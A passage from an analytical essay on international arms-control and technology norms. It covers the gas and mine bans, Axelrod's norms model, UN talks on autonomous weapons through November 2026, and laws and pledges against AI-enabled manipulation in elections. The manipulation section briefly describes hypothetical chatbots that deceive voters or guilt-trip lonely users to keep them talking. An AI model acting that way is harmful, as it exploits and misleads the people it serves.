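| Stated acceptance | Almost universal, including among the accused | Five members gone, one claiming to have suspended the treaty |
| Compliance | Poor in Syria; strong evidence of tear gas in Ukraine | Extensive use outside the treaty, signs of use inside it |
| Implementation in law and practice | Declared stockpiles destroyed; power to name attackers since 2018 | Clearance continues, but three former members plan production |
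| Reaction of others to violations | Air strikes, sanctions, loss of votes and council seats | Regret, and rejection of Ukraine's suspension |

Most of the world is still carrying out the mine ban. According to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the demining charity MAG, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and Croatia finished clearing its minefields in March 2026. Finland's exit from the treaty has complicated its close military cooperation with Sweden, which remains a member and reads the treaty strictly. The two now have to find ways to work together without Sweden breaching its obligations.

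### Whether violations kill a norm

Scholars began to study the decline of norms much later than their rise. Ryder McKeown, in *Norm Regress* (2009), argued that the norm against torture was slowly dying because the United States had challenged it after the attacks of September 2001. In McKeown's account, the Bush administration broke the rule and also reversed what the landmine campaigners had done, presenting a humanitarian question as one of national security so that the decision returned to governments. McKeown warned that further torture by liberal states could cause a worldwide crisis for the norm.

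Charli Carpenter, writing on Duck of Minerva, was not convinced by McKeown's evidence. It relied heavily on the American public's apathy, and she thought the reaction of other governments was the better measure. She also questioned the claim that violations do most damage when they come from a state with moral authority, since a state that tortures might lose its authority while the norm stays intact. But she accepted that declaring a norm no longer applies is different from breaking it and denying it. Campaigners often press governments to state their policy openly, and she concluded that, if McKeown is right, they may do better to let a government keep pretending to comply.

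Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn put more weight on punishment in *Why international norms disappear sometimes* (2012). When a state breaks a norm and goes unpunished, others learn that they can do the same, and a cascade of violations can follow. They expect a precise norm to collapse suddenly if circumstances change fast, and a vague one to weaken gradually. A reader who commented on Carpenter's post preferred their explanation to McKeown's because it allows a norm to disappear without a rival norm replacing it.

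The rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first bringing the crew to safety fits their account. Germany and Britain accepted it in 1936. German submarines were sinking ships without warning soon after war began in 1939, and the United States ordered its submarines to do the same in the Pacific within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At the Nuremberg trials, the judges declined to base the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rule, partly because the American navy had acted the same way.

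Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz reply in *Why norms rarely die* (2022) that such endings are uncommon. Norms change, are replaced or become obsolete when the practice they govern disappears, but violations seldom end them. A network of related norms and laws usually supports a norm, and violators generally prefer to hide, deny or reinterpret what they do, which leaves the rule in place. The norm against torture fits this argument so far. Obama banned the American practices in 2009, Congress wrote limits on interrogation into law in 2015, and governments that torture still deny it.

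All these theories fit the ban on gas better than the ban on mines. Syria and Russia attacked the evidence and the investigators but did not challenge the rule, as Percy and Sandholtz would expect. Governments punished them enough to prevent the cascade that Panke and Petersohn describe. The disputes over the mine treaty are about its application and its validity. Ukraine argues that the treaty does not apply during this war, and the five former members deny that a total ban is valid for a country in their position. By McKeown's reasoning, the former members' openness is more dangerous to the ban than secret use would have been. But by giving notice and leaving, they respected the rule that treaties bind their members, which they would have broken by staying in and cheating.

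The simplicity that helped both bans spread also made them inflexible. A total ban without reservations does not let a frightened government keep a few mines on one border, so it must either comply fully or leave. A looser rule might have kept the five countries in, but it would have permitted some of what the campaign set out to end.

### How armies answer violations

The mine ban binds each member whatever its enemy does, unlike the Geneva Protocol with its reservations. Ukraine's foreign ministry complains that because Russia never joined the treaty, Russia's mines have given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

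James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) tested how closely armies match their enemies' conduct. He compiled data on how the two sides in twentieth-century wars treated each other, covering separate issues such as poison gas, prisoners, the bombing of cities and the treatment of civilians. The better one side behaved, the better the other tended to behave, and the link was stronger where both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved better than those that had not, but ratification made little difference among other governments. Armies complied best with the rules on chemical weapons and worst with those on civilians.

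Morrow attributes the difference between issues to who controls violations. Commanders decide whether to use gas, so an enemy can treat a gas attack as policy and retaliate. Individual soldiers can rob or kill civilians against orders, so it is harder for an enemy to tell policy from indiscipline and to retaliate in a way that restores restraint. Shared treaties may strengthen reciprocity because they settle in advance what counts as a violation.

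The pattern is ambiguous in the same way as the mine exits. Two armies may both behave badly because each is responding to the other, or because a desperate war pushes both to do so. Morrow's data also concern enemies, who can retaliate directly. Most governments that hear of a gas attack are not fighting the attacker, so they can choose whether to punish it, and doing so has drawbacks and few direct benefits for them.

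### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod modeled that choice in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Under his definition, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish those who do not. Galan and Izquierdo programmed the model again in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and explained its rules in full.

Twenty players each get one chance per round to defect. Defecting earns a player 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 19. If everybody defected and nobody punished, each player would gain 3 points and lose 19, ending the round 16 down, whereas all would stay at zero if nobody defected. Each player has two traits. Boldness is how much risk of being seen the player will accept, and vengefulness is the probability that the player will punish a defection they see. A punishment takes 9 points from the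 defector and 2 from the punisher.

Let S be the chance that any one of the others sees the defection, and V their average vengefulness. The defector can expect to lose 19 × S × V × 9 points, or 171SV, so defection pays when

3 > 171SV, that is, when SV < 3/171, or about 1.75 per cent.

If the others punish half of the defections they see, defecting is worthwhile only when each of them has less than a 3.5 per cent chance of seeing it. If they punish one in seven, it is worthwhile up to a chance of about 12 per cent. These thresholds are low because there are 19 possible punishers. With only four, as might be the case among a handful of leading AI developers, the first threshold would rise to about 8 per cent.

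Deterrence is harder than it looks from these numbers, because vengefulness changes during the game. After every four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of their strategy and the lowest leave none, with occasional random mutations. A player who punishes loses 2 points and gets no benefit that the others don't share. Players who leave punishment to others therefore score higher and multiply, so vengefulness falls and boldness begins to raise scores. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse, and Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this.

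Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Any of the other 18 players who notices someone letting a defection pass can punish that player on the same terms. A player who looks away therefore loses 18 × S × V × 9 points on average, or 162SV, while one who punishes loses 2. Ignoring the points lost by punishing others who look away, punishing is the better choice once SV is above about 1.2 per cent. Axelrod found that metanorms could prevent defection if the players started out vengeful enough. American secondary sanctions work similarly, by penalising foreign banks that keep doing business with a country under sanctions.

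Galan and Izquierdo found this second result fragile. They had far more computing power than Axelrod, so they could run the model for much longer. They also showed mathematically that the starting conditions stop mattering in the long run, because mutations can eventually move the players from any combination of strategies to any other. Over that long run, with Axelrod's own numbers, metanorms fail to prevent defection most of the time. Small changes to the payoffs or to his arbitrary assumptions could also reverse his conclusions.

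The model leaves out much of what matters between states. It treats every player as equally strong, and nobody can veto an investigation or retaliate against those who punish. Still, its two probabilities, the chance that a defection is seen (S) and the chance that it is punished (V), help distinguish the two bans. In Syria, the government tried to keep S low by denying its attacks, and Russia's vetoes in 2017 helped it. The 2018 vote raised S again. The five states that left the mine treaty did so openly, so S was at its maximum, but they faced few consequences because V was close to zero.

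The rules of the game also suggest why a norm can fail after long success. While nobody defects, there is nothing to punish, so vengeful and lenient players score the same and vengefulness can decline unnoticed. When a player next defects, few of the others respond. Members of the mine treaty had never had to respond to a withdrawal before 2025, so their record gave no sign of how little they would do about one.

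## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

Most governments accepted the bans on gas and mines, although some later broke or left them. Governments have never agreed to ban autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners have sought a ban since 2012, longer than they have sought any other international norm on a use of AI. In late 2026, 163 governments voted for a UN resolution on these weapons, but the states that discuss them in Geneva could not agree even to negotiate a treaty.

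### What campaigners want to ban

Human Rights Watch and several other charities formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it in London the following April. Jody Williams and other veterans of the landmine campaign helped found it. By the end of 2024 the coalition had more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

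Most supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that target people and any that by their nature operate without "meaningful human control". They would allow the rest under rules that keep people in control. The ICRC, which took a similar position in 2021, suggested limits on what the permitted weapons may attack, how large an area they may cover and for how long. Such a treaty would ban a drone that searches a town for men with rifles and kills them, but would still allow a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

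Campaigners fear that software will mistake civilians for soldiers and that nobody will be held responsible. Better AI might eventually resolve the worry about mistakes, but campaigners also object on principle to letting a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. American diplomats argued in a 2018 working paper that autonomy could reduce civilian deaths, for instance by guiding weapons more precisely, and others have pointed out that machines do not panic or take revenge.

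### Why these weapons are hard to define

Autonomy is harder to recognise than a mine or a gas shell because it is a feature of software, and it comes in degrees. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and fire at missiles by themselves. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it picks up an enemy radar and then dives into it. Even an anti-personnel mine attacks without human action once it is laid, although it hardly selects a target.

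Many drones in Ukraine fall between remotely piloted and fully autonomous weapons. A pilot chooses a tank on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the radio link. But a software update could let the same drone look for another tank when it loses the first one, and nobody watching from outside would see the difference.

It is also hard to say how much human involvement amounts to control. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about twenty seconds checking each person a program called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. Because people approved the strikes, Lavender falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, even if the approval was close to automatic.

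Governments can also choose a definition that exempts the weapons they want. China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its proposed definition covers only weapons that meet several criteria, one of which is that nobody can stop them after launch, so an army could escape the ban by adding an off switch. In September 2026, after twelve years of talks, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

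### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers to show that governments can act before a weapon is in wide use. Several armies were then developing lasers that could burn a soldier's retina, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The ICRC gathered medical and military experts to study the injuries, and Human Rights Watch publicised American research programmes. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban in September 1995. A month later, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus to a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. No army is known to have used such weapons widely since.

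The blinding-laser protocol shows that governments can agree on a ban under the consensus rule. But governments also banned gas shells in 1899, before any army had them, and that ban lasted only until Germany found a use for gas. Blinding lasers were easier to give up. They were one type of device with one effect, armies had other ways to disable a soldier, and the protocol let them keep the lasers they used for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Autonomy, by contrast, can be added to almost any weapon, and armies expect a great deal from it. The protocol is therefore a better precedent for a narrow ban, such as one on autonomous weapons that target people, than for broad limits on autonomy.

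### Talks in Geneva

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. The landmine campaigners had left this forum because any state could block a decision. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. At their 2021 review conference, they could not agree to start treaty talks. According to Human Rights Watch, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate.

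In November 2023 members gave a group of government experts the vaguer task of agreeing on the elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft of these elements from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts the governments willing to start negotiating on that draft. The monitoring project, which is linked to the campaign, found 42 in September 2025, 46 by the end of that year and 76 in September 2026. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

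The draft lost some of its content as its support grew. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) calls the report that the experts adopted in September 2026 heavily watered down and blames both governments. The article appeared in a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

### Votes in New York

Supporters also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Austria has led one every year since 2023. Each draft goes first to the Assembly's disarmament committee and then, usually in December, to the full Assembly. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

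| Year | Disarmament committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163–5 | |

The figures for 2023 come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and those for 2024 from its report a year later. For 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the committee vote, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the final vote. The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the latest total, and Legal AF's *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (2026) adds the five votes against. Committee and final totals can differ simply because some delegates miss a vote, so year-to-year changes are meaningful only within one column.

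Russia and Belarus voted against all three resolutions that reached the full Assembly by 2025. India and Mali joined them in 2023, North Korea in 2024, and Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States in 2025. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained each time.

The opponents give different reasons. Russia says that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that the talks must consider states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). India has argued that a treaty would be premature and that the subject should be discussed in Geneva. It opposed the resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither opposed it nor abstained in 2025. Several opponents and abstainers also develop such weapons, so their legal arguments fit their military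 plans.

Fear of Russia seems to explain some of the other abstentions. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024, and four of them left the mine treaty soon afterwards. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025, when the resolution was milder.

None of the resolutions from 2023 to 2025 launched treaty negotiations. The 2023 resolution requested a report from the secretary-general, and the 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 resolution went no further because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed a mandate to negotiate. The 2025 resolution called on the experts in Geneva to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations" and did not provide for more consultations. The United States still voted against it, though it had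 not voted against either of the earlier resolutions.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Governments that dislike a treaty have offered political declarations instead. In February 2023 the United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI, which almost sixty states eventually endorsed. It committed them to steps such as testing their systems and training the people who use them, but banned no weapon. A separate series of summits produced non-binding texts in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, each supported by about sixty governments. China endorsed only the first. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither China nor the United States did.

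Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and covered a decision neither government wanted to automate. A year later, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Nuclear powers may accept a limit they have worded themselves but still refuse to let other states define it.

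In December 2025 the Assembly also voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI in general. Russia and the United States opposed this as well. The United States thus opposed even a modest UN process for discussing the voluntary norms it preferred.

### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. In August 2026 they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The experts' mandate was about to end, and the CCW's five-yearly review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what would follow.

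Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed the idea early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that delegates never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week.

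Løvold's account of the closed final session describes one concession after another. On Friday afternoon the draft provided for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood. This became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the experts were still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

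The final document gives the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms throughout, and Russia had resisted any commitment to binding limits.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the UN talks, defended the agreement to continue them as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate. In Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described the agreement as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

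Both views are partly right. The experts' previous task was to draft elements of an instrument, and they can now draft the instrument itself. The word "negotiate" would have put more pressure on governments to agree, but any of them could still have blocked the result. Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the experts now have to argue again over whether the instrument should forbid anything. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes a diplomat who attended as saying that a protocol "remains a possibility".

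### Why 163 votes did not produce a cascade

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states adopt them. That would be 65 UN members, and well over twice as many supported the first resolution in 2023. Committee support has since stayed between 156 and 164 states. Nearly every state willing to vote for such a resolution did so at once, so few were left to join in a later cascade.

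Voting for these resolutions also committed governments to very little. Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more demanding. Automated Decision Research has recorded 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general. During the review conference, the campaign counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one. In September, 76 had been willing to negotiate on the draft before them. Many supporters also take little part in the talks. Only 49 countries spoke at the experts' session in March 2026, some of them on behalf of groups. A large UN vote against AI-enabled manipulation would be equally weak evidence of a norm if the resolution required nothing of its supporters.

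The 76 states are better evidence of momentum, since their number grew by thirty in nine months. But almost none of that growth came from the states whose restraint matters most. These are Russia, the United States, China and Israel, which can build autonomous weapons in quantity and have enemies or rivals against whom they might use them. A military power deciding whether to join will consider whether its main rivals have joined, not how many governments without such weapons have. If the United States waits for Russia and China, and they wait for the United States, support elsewhere can grow without changing their positions.

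The harm is also harder to show than it was with mines. Surgeons could recognize a mine wound, but a drone inflicts the same wound whether a pilot or its software chose the target, so hospital records cannot provide the kind of evidence that helped start the landmine campaign. Campaigners have to object to how the target was chosen, usually without access to records of the decision.

### Use on the battlefield

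A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had chosen any targets themselves, and their Turkish manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, armies have since used armed drones that can strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

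The war in Ukraine creates the strongest pressure towards autonomy. Deen quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties there. People still fly most of these drones by remote control, so the casualties are not evidence of widespread autonomous killing. But both armies jam radio links, and a drone that can finish an attack without its pilot is much more likely to hit its target. Better jamming by one side therefore gives the other a reason to automate more of the attack.

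Other governments have reacted far more to the technology than to any particular use of it. They vote for resolutions and make speeches, but none appears to have imposed sanctions on another for using an autonomous weapon. They have no agreed rule to enforce and seldom have proof of such use. Western governments that objected to it would also have to criticise Ukraine, which they arm, as well as Russia. In Axelrod's terms, a defection is unlikely to be seen and unlikely to be punished. Meanwhile, armies may settle through practice how much human control is enough, as Bode and Huelss expected.

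| Sign of strength | Proposed norm against autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| Stated acceptance | Broad concern, but several leading military powers reject a binding ban |
| Compliance | Hard to judge without an agreed rule; reported use is limited but hard to verify |
| Implementation in law and practice | National policies and voluntary declarations, but no treaty |
| Reaction of others to violations | General appeals, with no known penalties |

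National policies mostly regulate autonomous weapons rather than forbid them. A 2012 US directive, revised in 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials before the armed forces developed or fielded certain autonomous weapons. Some AI companies also restrict military use of their models.

### A treaty outside Geneva

After the conference, Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty must seek it elsewhere. They could convene their own talks, as the landmine campaigners did, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. Rauf expects them to wait for the outcome of the work in 2027 and 2028 before deciding. Waiting keeps the military powers in the talks but gives armies two more years to grow dependent on the technology.

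A treaty among willing states could settle a definition and forbid members to make or sell the banned weapons. Even if Russia stayed out, people whom members' armies would otherwise have attacked with such weapons would be safer. But the leading developers of autonomous weapons would probably reject the treaty, whereas most of the biggest mine producers signed the landmine treaty. Autonomy also depends on software and commercial parts, which are much harder to keep out of a war than finished mines.

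The treaty banning nuclear weapons is an example of supporters going ahead without the critical states. The UN General Assembly voted by majority to open negotiations, and governments adopted the text in 2017. By October 2025 the treaty had 74 members, more than a third of all states, but none of them had nuclear weapons. Such a treaty may strengthen the case against a weapon over decades, but no nuclear-armed state has yet disarmed because of this one.

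A narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have better prospects than a general one. Armed forces could still use autonomous weapons to defend ships against missiles and to attack tanks, so governments that feel threatened would have less reason to refuse to join or to withdraw later. But the ban would be harder to police than the mine ban, because a drone built to recognise vehicles might need only new software to recognise people.

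## Rules against AI-enabled manipulation, 2016–2026

Governments have argued since 2014 about what an autonomous weapon is, and manipulation is even harder to define because democratic politics consists largely of people trying to change each other's minds. The existing rules are an old principle of international law, a European ban, a convention that has not taken effect and a company pledge that has expired.

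Online manipulation became an urgent concern in 2016, before AI could write convincingly. Russian operators posed as Americans on social media during the US presidential election, and Russian military hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged thirteen Russians over the fake accounts. Lying to voters about a candidate is not in itself a federal crime, so the charges were conspiracy, fraud and identity theft.

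### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

AI-enabled manipulation is the use of AI to change people's beliefs or choices by deception, concealment or the exploitation of weaknesses such as loneliness or panic. Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, as when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling date to keep them at home. Manipulation doesn't require false statements, though. A chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off is manipulating them even if everything it writes is true. A chatbot that tells a voter it will argue for higher taxes, and then does so, is persuading, even if its arguments are bad, because the voter knows what it is doing and can weigh them.

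Manipulation is hard to separate from ordinary persuasion in practice. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Charities choose the saddest photograph, and parties frighten voters about their opponents. A rule against every appeal to emotion would forbid most advertising, but a rule against only false statements would not cover a chatbot that makes users feel guilty. Governments are more likely to agree on a rule that names one recognisable act, as the bans on poison gas and landmines did.

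### Three narrower norms

One possible norm is that no state should run covert AI campaigns in another country's elections. Outsiders may notice the fake accounts, but they can seldom prove who runs them. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 invented political personas for its clients. The campaigns looked like the work of a state, but Anthropic found no link to one, according to Candid.Technology. Opposition parties and rival governments would object to such a campaign, but the targeted country's government might not if the campaign had helped it win.

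Another candidate norm is that nobody should use AI to pose as a real person, whether by imitating a particular individual or by letting people believe that a chatbot is human. Imitations of a particular individual are easier to expose than invented people because the victim can deny having said the words, although a politician can also falsely dismiss a genuine recording as AI. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that almost all participants in one experiment realised they were talking to an AI, but the researcher expected that soon nobody would be able to tell. Many groups have reason to object to impersonation, including banks, police forces and the politicians whose voices criminals copy.

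The last candidate norm is that nobody should design AI to exploit psychological weakness. A violation would be visible mainly inside the company, in its training methods and its tests of what keeps users talking. Outsiders usually learn about these practices from leaks and lawsuits. Parents have sued chatbot companies in the United States over harm to their children, and consumer groups would support them. Foreign governments have less reason to complain, since most of the harm is to a company's own customers.

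### The requirement of coercion

International law already forbids states to intervene in each other's internal affairs. The International Court of Justice set out the test in 1986, when it ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. An act is unlawful intervention if it concerns a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system, and if it uses coercion, which the court called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention.

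An election clearly meets the first condition. Coercion is harder to establish, because a voter who believes a lie still chooses freely in the usual sense. Most international lawyers accept that a state would break the rule by changing another country's vote count. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that cyber operations which manipulate an electoral system to alter the result must be a breach. Sending voters a false polling date could also be a breach, since it deprives them of their vote. Using fake accounts to persuade voters probably does not break the rule as traditionally read.

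Some governments and scholars favour a broader reading of the rule against intervention. They argue that a state can lose control of its own decisions through deception as well as force. New Zealand stated in 2020 that a prolonged disinformation campaign could amount to unlawful intervention if it significantly undermined a country's response to a pandemic. This reading would extend the rule to large covert campaigns, but it might also cover foreign broadcasters and human rights groups that a government accuses of destabilising it. The UN's eleven cyber norms mostly concern damage to computer systems, so they do not settle whether the broader reading is correct.

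The record of the major powers also makes the principle hard to invoke. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000. The United States made 81 of them, and most of the 117 were covert.

### What the European Union forbids

The closest thing to a legal ban on AI-enabled manipulation is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. To show a breach of its main clause, a regulator has to establish each of the following:

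1. **The act.** Someone sold an AI system, put it into service or used it, so the ban covers both developers and users.
2. **The technique.** The system used subliminal methods that people cannot consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. **The distortion.** The aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A harmful effect is enough, even if nobody intended it.
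4. **The decision.** People made a choice that they would not otherwise have made.
5. **The harm.** The choice caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

A second clause forbids AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the AI need not use a hidden or deceptive technique. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

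These elements fit fraud and predatory sales much better than politics. If a chatbot talks a confused pensioner into a ruinous loan, the decision and the harm are easy to identify. If it persuades a voter to switch parties, a regulator would have to prove that the voter would not have switched otherwise and that switching was a significant harm. Few regulators in a democracy would want to argue the second point. The act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrain the use of such systems by Europe's own intelligence services.

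Article 50 of the act separately requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and requires labels on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of people or events. It began to apply in August 2026, according to *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026). That May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had agreed to weaken or postpone some of the act's other duties for industry and to ban AI applications that can create sexualised deepfakes, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Koever, 2026). The United States had outlawed the publication of such images without consent a year earlier. Both measures against sexualised deepfakes fit Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis, since these images have identifiable victims, unlike deepfakes that mislead an electorate.

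### A convention waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. It obliges its parties to protect democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely. Parties choose their own measures, so the convention supports action against manipulation but does not ban any particular technique. They may exempt activities that protect their national security.

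The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Because the EU is not a member, four more parties, including three members, must ratify the convention before it binds anyone. It had one ratification two years after it opened for signature, while the landmine treaty gained 40 ratifications in ten months.

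Parties may also decide how far to apply the convention to private companies. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. The convention would therefore add little to existing law in Europe. Its main value would be to commit countries without a comparable law, such as Japan or the United States.

### The Munich accord and what became of it

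At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, ahead of elections in more than 40 countries, technology companies promised to take "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI content (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). Twenty-seven companies eventually signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X.

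The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) gives a usefully precise definition of its target, which is convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that fake what candidates or election officials say or do, or that mislead voters about how to vote. The definition leaves out written text, and therefore nearly everything a chatbot does. The accord also excludes models made for research or mainly for business customers. Signatories committed to eight steps, but only "through 2024". These included working on watermarks, detecting fakes on their platforms and reporting publicly on their progress.

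A year later the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reviewed what the companies had reported. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85 per cent of the companies had answered questions from Senator Mark Warner, but only twelve of the 27 had answered the institute's questions. Across three opportunities to report, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average. Google gave concrete details, such as a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" but named no specific measures. The Brennan Center could not verify the companies' claims because the accord did not provide for audits or set a common measure of progress. It also found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election.

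The companies did not renew the accord. The Munich Security Conference lists a round table in February 2025 as the last follow-up event. In March 2026, Warner (2026) wrote to technology companies again and described voluntary efforts such as the accord, together with a patchwork of state laws, as some of the "only meaningful interventions" before that year's US midterm elections. Mills reports that by September federal courts had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii, ruling that they violated freedom of speech.

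Companies instead wrote separate policies. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared them that June. OpenAI banned the use of its products for mass campaign messages and refused political advertising. Anthropic tested its models with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and two of the models responded appropriately at least 99.8 per cent of the time. Microsoft had not updated its plans from the previous election, Meta gave no information about safeguards for its AI models, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had no clear election policy. Bernard adds that American conservatives were accusing AI companies of political bias, which made any work on elections risky for the companies.

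The accord's pledge therefore never became a norm. Some companies continued the work voluntarily, but the other signatories did not penalize those that stopped, and competitors that had never signed were under no pressure to do the same work.

### Information security and free speech

Russia and China have long wanted rules on foreign influence, but their version is much broader than the Western one. A 2009 agreement among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including Russia and China, listed as a threat any information that harms another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment. Under this idea of information security, a news report about corruption can count as an attack, just as a virus in a power grid can. In 2020 President Vladimir Putin offered the United States a mutual guarantee of non-interference in elections, but no agreement followed.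 China's October 2023 proposal for AI governance opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' affairs.

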